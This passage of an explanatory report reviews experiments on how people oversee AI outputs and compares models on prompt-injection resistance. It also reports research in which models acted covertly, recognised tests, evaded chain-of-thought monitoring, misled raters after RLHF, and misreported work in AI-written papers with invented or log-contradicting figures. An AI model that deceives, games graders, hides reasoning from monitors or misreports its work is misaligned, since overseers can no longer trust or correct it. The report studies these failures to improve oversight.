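When the checks failed, participants readily identified the faulty code, since a comment described the problem and they could not move on until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether such a failure made people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

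This looks like automation complacency returning within minutes, but the evidence is thin. The second group had only six people. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had made people more alert only temporarily, their fix rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The difference between 50% and 9% remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, seeing a visible failure first made no difference to the fix rate.

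A larger improvement came between the two halves of the session. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and their fix rate for silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but they got better at recognizing a defect. Practice could explain some of this gain, because there was no comparison group that did the second half without seeing the results. Still, an interface could provide this kind of feedback, which reviewers of silent defects normally lack. Even after this feedback, participants who missed a defect still rated their confidence close to 4 out of 5.

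### Turning silent errors into visible ones

An automatic check that a charge and an equal refund add up to zero would have exposed the billing defect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states the general principle that a good verification interface gives the reviewer a practical way to find out that an output is wrong, whereas an explanation describes why it might be right. For example, an agent that changes how a program retries a failed connection can write a paragraph saying that the new code will not overload the server, but the reviewer learns more from a test that uses a simulated clock to run the code through a failure and a recovery.

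This is a design principle rather than an experimental result, but it fits the experiments fairly well. The check marks in Microsoft's interface gave people reasons to accept an answer, and their confidence rose although they caught no more errors. The failed checks in the programming study gave people a reason to reject the code, and they did. A written check also shares an advantage with training, since it can run on every later version of the code without anyone's attention.

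Someone still has to write the right check, however, and a developer may be tempted to leave that to an AI too. The reviewer then has to judge the check instead of the code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result and raise an error if it is not. Participants correctly judged 74% of the valid assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

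One faulty assertion checked a function that looks for two numbers close together in a list. The assertion should have skipped only the comparison of a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it could raise an error when the function had correctly found a duplicate.

Adding a plain-language explanation brought no overall benefit. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident than with no explanation. With 86 participants, the experiment provides firmer evidence than the Microsoft study that an interface can raise confidence without improving judgment. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current model would presumably write fewer faulty ones, but that is no reason to think people would be better at spotting those that remain.

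A passing check can also mislead reviewers. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treat test results as guarantees that code is correct. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should show what a passing check establishes and highlight the requirements it leaves untested. In the billing task, such a display could have pointed to refunds, but the team did not test whether reviewers would act on it.

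## Experiments on helping human raters judge AI answers

The people who rate AI answers for developers are overseers too, although they do most of this work before the public sees a product. Developers use the ratings to train and test models, so improving the rating interface can also improve the model.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), an early attempt to help raters, was a language model that pointed out bugs in code written by AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) recounts that people did better with CriticGPT than on their own, but no better than CriticGPT alone. Another proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This has helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge did not. Both methods have a person and an AI work on every item, while the alternative is to give some items to the person and the rest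 to the AI.

### Sending only the uncertain answers to people

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this with fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users, and had three specially trained raters settle whether each was accurate. They then compared how an AI fact-checker and a pool of online workers judged the same sentences. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The workers had no special skill in fact-checking but could do their own research online.

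The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a single worker and 80.6% for the majority vote of several workers. These averages alone give no reason to involve the workers.

The routing rule measures the AI fact-checker's confidence by its consistency. The fact-checker judges the same sentence 50 times, and a program discards the badly formatted attempts, which leaves about 33. The most common verdict becomes the AI's answer, and the share of remaining attempts that agree with it becomes its confidence. If the confidence is above 62%, the rule keeps the AI's answer. Otherwise, it uses the workers' majority vote.

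This rule sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people. On those sentences the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority 71.3%. If *s* is the share of items sent to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of the people and the AI on those items, routing changes overall accuracy by

s × (h − a)

People rated only 14.6% of the sentences, about a seventh, and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those. This raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, even though people were less accurate than the AI across all the sentences.

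Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. However, a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 uncertain sentences.

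| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other published figures.)

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning did best when the AI was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The losses from this overreliance nearly canceled out the gains because the routing rule, by design, selected sentences on which the AI was wrong about 40% of the time. Showing only quotes helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who see only quotes still have to draw the conclusion themselves, and the quotes may be good evidence even when the AI has misread them.

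Showing raters only the AI's verdict did not significantly harm their judgments, but showing it with reasoning or a confidence score did. The added information seems to have made wrong verdicts more persuasive, even though every version carried warnings that the AI could be mistaken. Another group saw two sets of arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. They did no better than unaided raters, possibly because there was so much text that they ignored it.

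In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that people accept bad advice mainly because they have too little reason to check it, though an all-or-nothing bonus is a fairly crude incentive.

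Showing quotes was the only one of nine kinds of help to produce a statistically significant overall improvement. With nine kinds tested, that one result could be due to chance. All nine also made raters slower.

### What happened as raters gained experience

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran the version with quotes again with 264 people. The majority judged 84.5% of the uncertain sentences correctly, and combining their answers with the AI's raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. That is 2 points better than routing to unaided people, but the comparison is flawed because the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while this later round was open to people who had already practiced by taking part.

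A final round suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Individual raters without help judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3% earlier, which is a slightly larger improvement than quotes had produced. When Jain and colleagues combined these raters' majority votes with the AI's answers, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. Much of the apparent benefit of the better display may therefore have come from more experienced raters.

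Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A plausible explanation is that experienced raters could already find good sources, so the quotes added little, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. The weaker raters may also have dropped out between rounds, which would make practice look more effective than it was.

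A developer with a rating budget may gain as much from keeping the same raters as from redesigning their screen. A developer who tests a new screen only on beginners could choose one that makes experienced raters perform worse.

### Measuring how much people could add

Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested routing and assistance on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. They compared these answers with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

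Shi and colleagues define two quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. The risk, *R*, is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. For unaided people and Sonnet, the items divided as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

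Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and people 62.5%. A perfect router, which always picks a right answer when either source has one, would be right 78.0% of the time. Its gain over the better source is the smaller of the opportunity Ω, the share of items only people got right, and the risk *R*, the share only Sonnet got right. Here that gain is 12.7 points. A real router improves on Sonnet alone only if it sends people more items that only they get right than items that only Sonnet gets right.

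People would have more chances to correct Sonnet if they and the AI found different questions hard. If their accuracies stayed the same but their errors were unrelated, people would be right and Sonnet wrong on 21.7% of items. The actual share is 9 points lower because of the kind of covariance that Strigini and colleagues described for people and software reading X-rays.

People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but on seven of the eight datasets their answers corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini's answers did. A second model may therefore be more accurate than people but less useful for catching the first model's mistakes.

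Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models made mistakes, so their 12.7% figure does not apply to oversight in general. They rejected several other tasks because a model already did too well, which would have left people few errors to correct. One of these was spotting hidden backdoors in code, where their screening model scored 95.8%.

### Help that made people repeat the AI's mistakes

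Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the share that people answered correctly fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw Sonnet's list. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw Gemini's smaller questions. People with help did better on questions the models got right, which offset these losses in the average.

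The 36.7% is close to a catch rate, but unaided raters answered the question themselves instead of checking the AI's answer. With Sonnet's list, the opportunity falls from 12.7% to about 7% of all items. An organization that measured only overall accuracy would think the list had almost no effect.

One question was about an AI trading agent that had bought shares after repeated insider tips. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips, so the correct answer was that the report was not deceptive. All three unaided raters got this right. Three other raters saw an AI-generated list of both answers with reasons for each, and all three called the report deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have had doubts but followed the list's argument for that answer anyway.

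The smaller questions could also mislead raters even when the model could answer correctly. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fit two clues. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its intermediate questions and answers. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had supplied and arrived at a different wrong director. The method also left raters little to do. On the set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers in advance.

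These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because Shi and colleagues recruited participants for each condition in separate studies and cannot show that they were randomly assigned. Some of the advice was also worse than it needed to be, since the assistants could not search the web. On one set of factual questions, the list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Still, the drop in corrections was similar for two models and two kinds of help.

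An earlier project with some of the same researchers found a milder version of this pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 122 questions where the model was unsure. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, so asking several people had already provided most of the benefit.

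Xu and colleagues also tried breaking questions into parts. This helped with long reading passages, but accuracy on the deception questions fell to zero. In a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was what the people answering them were supposed to check.

### Why routing failed on broader tasks

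Routing improved accuracy by 1.6 points in the fact-checking study but by almost nothing elsewhere. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3% on 952 test questions, far too small a gain to distinguish from chance with that many questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

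In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was much more accurate than people (68.9% against 49.9%). People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so there was less to gain from sending items to people. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and models were about equally accurate, so the main obstacle was identifying which items to send.

A router that uses the AI's confidence to decide which questions to send to people can find the AI's mistakes only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 68% for Gemini's. Xu and colleagues found about 50% for GPT-5-mini on deception questions, so the score was useless for deciding which of those questions to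 send to people.

Correcting a model's confidence scores to match its average accuracy does not help identify which answers are wrong. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, a developer can change every score to 60%, but right and wrong answers will still have the same score.

The failures were concentrated where oversight matters most. Among clearly specified but unsafe tasks for a household robot, people correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a rule based on consistency treated those answers as certain. On the robot and deception questions, three different routers all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five datasets.

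Using a model's confidence to decide which answers people review therefore depends on the model as much as the interface, as it did when Chatrath and colleagues sent uncertain patient audits to clinicians. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, that answer won't reach the people who might have caught the error.

### Law students checking court files

The clearest success comes from debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles. When a person does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side, which is called a default judgment. Court attorneys first check that the files meet the legal requirements, spending about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment and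 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

One experiment tested an assistant that finds the relevant pages in a case file, copies quotes from them, and checks that each quote appears in the file. It then recommends whether to mark a requirement as satisfied, with links to the quoted pages. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. They had up to ten minutes per case.

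Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took 25.9% less time. The table compares accuracy on four of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
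| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students using the assistant were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although Worledge and colleagues did not show that the difference was more than chance. The students accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

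The last row of the table does not show how much better students with the assistant were at catching excessive requests. In the 18 reviews where the plaintiff had asked for more than the complaint allowed, unaided students caught 11 and students with the assistant caught 17. Accuracy rose by only about one point because students with the assistant also rejected slightly more valid requests. A court that cares more about preventing people from paying money they do not owe than about avoiding delays for debt collectors would value the assistant's help much more than the accuracy figure suggests.

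### What could explain the difference

Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. The court study's headline gain is measured against people working alone, and by that standard Gemini's smaller questions also helped a little, raising accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues set a harder test, which is to beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, people with AI failed that test on average. By the same test, the court study's gains shrink to a few points and may be due to chance.

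The quality of the AI's advice also matters. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and that showing its verdict raises a rater's accuracy by *g* when the AI is right and lowers it by *l* when the AI is wrong. The verdict helps the rater on average when

a × g > (1 − a) × l

In the fact-checking study, *g* was about 15 points and *l* about 16, so showing the verdict and reasoning helps as long as the AI is right slightly more than half the time. The AI judged about 60.5% of the uncertain sentences correctly, which gives a gain of 2 to 3 points. If it had been right 90% of the time and raters had reacted the same way, the gain would have been about 12 points. The court assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so following it was usually a good idea.

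But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a rater who gains 12 points by following a very accurate AI may still be less accurate than the AI alone, whereas the law students were at least as accurate as their assistant. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help works best where people can check an answer faster than they can find it. Finding a payment date takes time when files average 55 pages, but checking a quoted date takes seconds. The students saved the most time on requirements that involved searching through many pages.

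Raters have no such shortcut when the question is about deception. Those who judged the trading agent's report already had the relevant words in front of them and needed a sound interpretation. The AI's reasons gave them an interpretation but no quick way to test it. The same applies to choosing between two replies, where the correct answer is the one another person preferred.

The reviewers also differed. The law students trained in person for over an hour on real case files, while most of the other participants were online workers with a short introduction. Training could explain some of the gap, given how much the fact-checkers improved with practice. The court study is also limited because the students used the assistant for only one session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether reviewers keep opening the quoted pages once they learn that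 the assistant is usually right.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The court study did not test quotes without recommendations, and neither Shi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested evidence without suggested answers. Shi and colleagues recommend testing that next, along with asking raters for their own answer before showing them any advice. For detecting deception, useful evidence might be the entry in an agent's activity log that contradicts its message, which a rater could check as quickly as a payment date. This would work only if the agent could not alter the log.

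## Tests of what training and model choice change

Most of the experiments so far kept the model fixed and changed what people saw. Developers and outside testers also run tests that vary the model. They give the same tasks to several models, or to one model before and after training, and count how often each makes a mistake when no person checks its work. They can estimate the error rate *p*, and how much a better model would lower it, from these counts.

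### Choosing a model that resists planted instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. The user may never see the hidden text, so resisting the attack depends largely on the model.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside tester hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or enabling financial fraud. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results, along with a separate study of 1,053 people reviewing commands. The injection test itself involved no human reviewers.

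| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access, no automated reviewer | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards (average) | 0.09% |
| Latest Claude models with Anthropic's automated reviewer | 0% |

The 0.09% matches two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 attempts on each of three models. OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks on Sol by about 69%, but it would have needed to cut them by 99.5% to match an unguarded Claude model. In this test, switching models reduced successful attacks far more than adding a reviewer to the weaker model.

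Anthropic paid for the test and sells the winning models. The attackers had tuned their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, retried 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Trajectory Labs' attacks may therefore have been unusually hard for any model to resist. Anthropic may also have fixed some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its successors, which would give the newer Claude models an advantage in this test. Attacks tuned on Sol might well have produced a smaller gap.

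The order of the models is less doubtful, because a separate benchmark ranked them the same way. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 tries: 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for Sol. Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 20.8%, so a company that upgraded from GPT-5.5 to Sol barely reduced its risk. A company that instead chose Luna, a smaller model in Sol's family, more than doubled its risk, to 43.9%.

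### One model, many error rates

OpenAI's own figure for Sol is much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker sent directly through chat, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. On the benchmark that Schneier reports, a single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, rising to 20.0% with 15 tries. The highest of these rates for Sol is about 400 times the lowest. A buyer could not tell which model resists attacks better by comparing one developer's chat figure with another's agent figure, and VentureBeat found that four large developers publish results for different settings.

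Even a fair comparison covers only one kind of failure. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, set by specialists from US national laboratories, and asked each to write up its results. According to Inc. Russia, about 114 of the 135 papers failed a check for scientific integrity. Most often the system described work it had not done. Some papers gave figures that did not match the system's logs.

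GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without a violation, Sol produced 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced 4. The other six systems produced none, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had resisted nearly every planted instruction in Trajectory Labs' test. A buyer concerned mainly with resistance to hijacking would choose one of those two over Sol, but one who cared more about truthful reports might choose Sol, even though it failed the integrity check on 9 of its 15 papers.

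This ranking deserves some suspicion because GPT-6 Astra was the judge and also came first. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. But it is easier to judge whether a claim contradicts a log than to judge a paper's quality, and the 84% failure rate would still be high if many of the judgments were wrong. A rate that high also makes agents' reports a poor basis for supervising them.

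### Index scores and hand-graded work

Buyers often start from a general ranking, such as the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on that index. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

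The score is the share of grading criteria an output meets, using the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A month earlier, the two companies' previous models had both scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). So a large gap opened within one round of releases, and it barely showed in the index. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was about as small, one model doing very badly on a few tasks could account for much of the gap.

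Hong and colleagues note that the models may have satisfied the easier items, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 35% of the work still needs a person. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. This was a silent defect, because a reader who saw only the conclusion would have mistaken a setup error for a discovery.

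As models improve, the need for checking disappears one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. For the other tasks, a buyer who picks the higher-scoring model still has to pay someone to review and fix its work, though probably for less time.

The better model can also cost more. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on most of OpenAI's launch charts, the company's models match Anthropic's scores for far less money. OpenAI chose the charts, but if the difference is real, a company could spend the savings on reviewers.

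### Training against covert behavior

Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in almost every other way too. It is cleaner to measure one model before and after training. OpenAI did this in 2025 with Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, and published a summary as *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*.

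OpenAI tried to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert action, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. It wrote principles that forbade covert action and strategic deception, then trained the models to reason about those principles before acting. This method, called deliberative alignment, teaches a model the rule and its reasons along with the approved action, unlike simply penalizing bad behavior. The researchers then tested the models in situations unlike those used in training.

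Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, a factor of about 32, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. By the earlier rule that a developer can drop the reviewer once *k* exceeds 1/(1 − d), the trained o3 without a reviewer would let through fewer covert actions than the untrained o3 with a reviewer who caught less than about 97% of them. No human reviewers in the experiments described so far came close to catching 97%.

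That conclusion holds only if the models behave in use as they did in the test, and they may not. The models sometimes remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made such remarks more common. OpenAI and Apollo also found that this belief made a model less likely to act covertly, while the belief that it wasn't being tested made covert action more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the test.

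A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test, and does so at a rate *b* otherwise. If it recognizes a share *w* of the tests, the measured rate is

b × (1 − w)

If the model recognized half of the tests, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 0.8% in real use, still far below 13%. Recognition could explain the whole drop only if o3 went from recognizing none of the tests to recognizing 97% of them, which seems like a lot for a model from 2025. The training therefore probably reduced covert behavior substantially, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

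Training of this sort could also teach a model to hide its covert actions better, and a test that counts only detected actions would record that as success. Microsoft will face the same problem when it tests whether its models stop when told to.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Newer models recognize tests more often, so the 0.4% figure is a less reliable guide to their behavior. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's review for thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI found that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches what its developer and users intend. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

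GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But a new model with an unchanged error rate can be harder to oversee if its reports omit more and its reasoning reveals less (*p* stays the same while *d* falls).

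Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. This fits what OpenAI and Apollo found about models that recognize when they are being tested, but nobody has measured how much GPT-6.2 Astra's score depends on that recognition.

Results for the previous generation were more encouraging. On the office tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer unwanted outcomes than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a new evaluation modeled on the July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and presents the model as much better at understanding what users want and at restraining its own behavior. These comparisons are between whole models, so they can't show which change in training produced the improvement.

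Anthropic makes a broader and vaguer claim about its latest model, Fable 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company says the model did as well as its recent models, or better, on most measures of alignment. That claim doesn't specify which measures got worse, which would matter to a buyer who depends on one of them.

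### When training rewards persuasion

Developers can also accidentally make checking harder through the ratings they train on, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the rating procedure described at the start.) Wen's team trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes per item to judge whether the results were right.

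People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were not correct more often. People approved incorrect answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. No one had trained them to mislead people, but the training rewarded approval, and misleading people was one way to get it.

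The incentive is easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that raters approve, and *e* the share of wrong answers that they approve. The approval rate is

a × t + (1 − a) × e

A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half its answers are right, and raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. If the model gets 60% of its answers right, approval rises to 64%. If it still gets half right but convinces raters to approve 50% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 65%. If both changes are equally easy to learn, training will favor persuasion.

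For wrong answers, the catch rate *d* is 1 − *e*. If raters caught 60% of wrong answers before training and *e* then rises by 24 points, they catch 36%, and the number of wrong answers that get through rises by 60% even though the model makes no more mistakes. Better rating tools counteract this directly by stopping more wrong answers. By lowering *e*, they also increase the reward for being right, which depends on the difference between *t* and *e*. Here, tools that cut *e* from 40% to 10% would raise the reward for a 10-point gain in accuracy from 4 points to 7.

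The models in Wen's experiments were small by current standards, and the human evaluators had little time. Developers have since come to rely more on automated graders, but the formula applies to any grader that sometimes approves wrong answers. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of the result, being very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. His evidence is his own use and other users' complaints, so it can't establish that the graders caused this.

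### Training for answers that people can check

If training can make wrong answers harder to catch, it might also make them easier to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea on school mathematics problems with known answers.

They had noticed a side effect of ordinary training. When they rewarded a strong model only for getting the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. So they added a second, weaker model as a checker and trained the two in rounds:

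1. The checker learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The strong model, in a "helpful" role, earned rewards for right solutions that the checker accepted.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the checker accepted.
4. The checker then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the next round began.

The sneaky role keeps the checker from accepting solutions just because they sound reassuring. Over successive rounds, people became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, even though the weaker model had done all the checking during training. Developers may therefore not need a person to rate every solution.

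The helpful model solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, so making the work easier to check reduced accuracy. A company that leaves a model unsupervised should choose the more accurate one, but a company with competent reviewers might let fewer errors through by using the one whose work is easier to check.

The method also depends on someone knowing the right answer during training, which is easy for school mathematics but much harder for judging whether a message is deceptive. People got worse at spotting the sneaky model's mistakes as training continued, so the developer has to keep that model away from users.

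### What a test without failures proves

None of the 720 attacks on each Claude model succeeded when Anthropic's automated reviewer was running. The true success rate need not be zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

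(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%, or one success in 240. If an agent faced 10,000 such attacks, around 40 could succeed without contradicting the test.

But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and an agent that resists a trick once will probably resist it again, so the 720 attempts were not independent. If all ten repeats of a scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts and the bound would be about 4%. The right figure is between 0.4% and 4%. Schneier's figures for Sol suggest that repeats tend to have the same result. With a 3.1% chance on each try, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 38% of the time, and the actual figure was 20%.

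The bound also applies only to situations like the ones tested, and an attacker can look for others. In a public challenge that Willison describes, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the bound is 0.05%. Willison was impressed, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through. Schneier likewise thinks that defenses against specific attacks are getting much better but that preventing all attacks is impossible.

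By the same bound, showing that a model does something catastrophic less than once in 100,000 tasks would take 300,000 independent tasks without a catastrophe. Developers can automate much of that testing, but a comparable test of a human reviewer would take far more labor. To establish that a reviewer misses no more than 0.4% of errors, an experimenter would have to plant about 720 errors, and the reviewer would have to catch them all. At the six and a half minutes per answer that people spent with Microsoft's flowchart display, that comes to 78 hours of checking. The reviewer would be more tired by the end and might perform differently than at the start.

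### Doubts inside the laboratories

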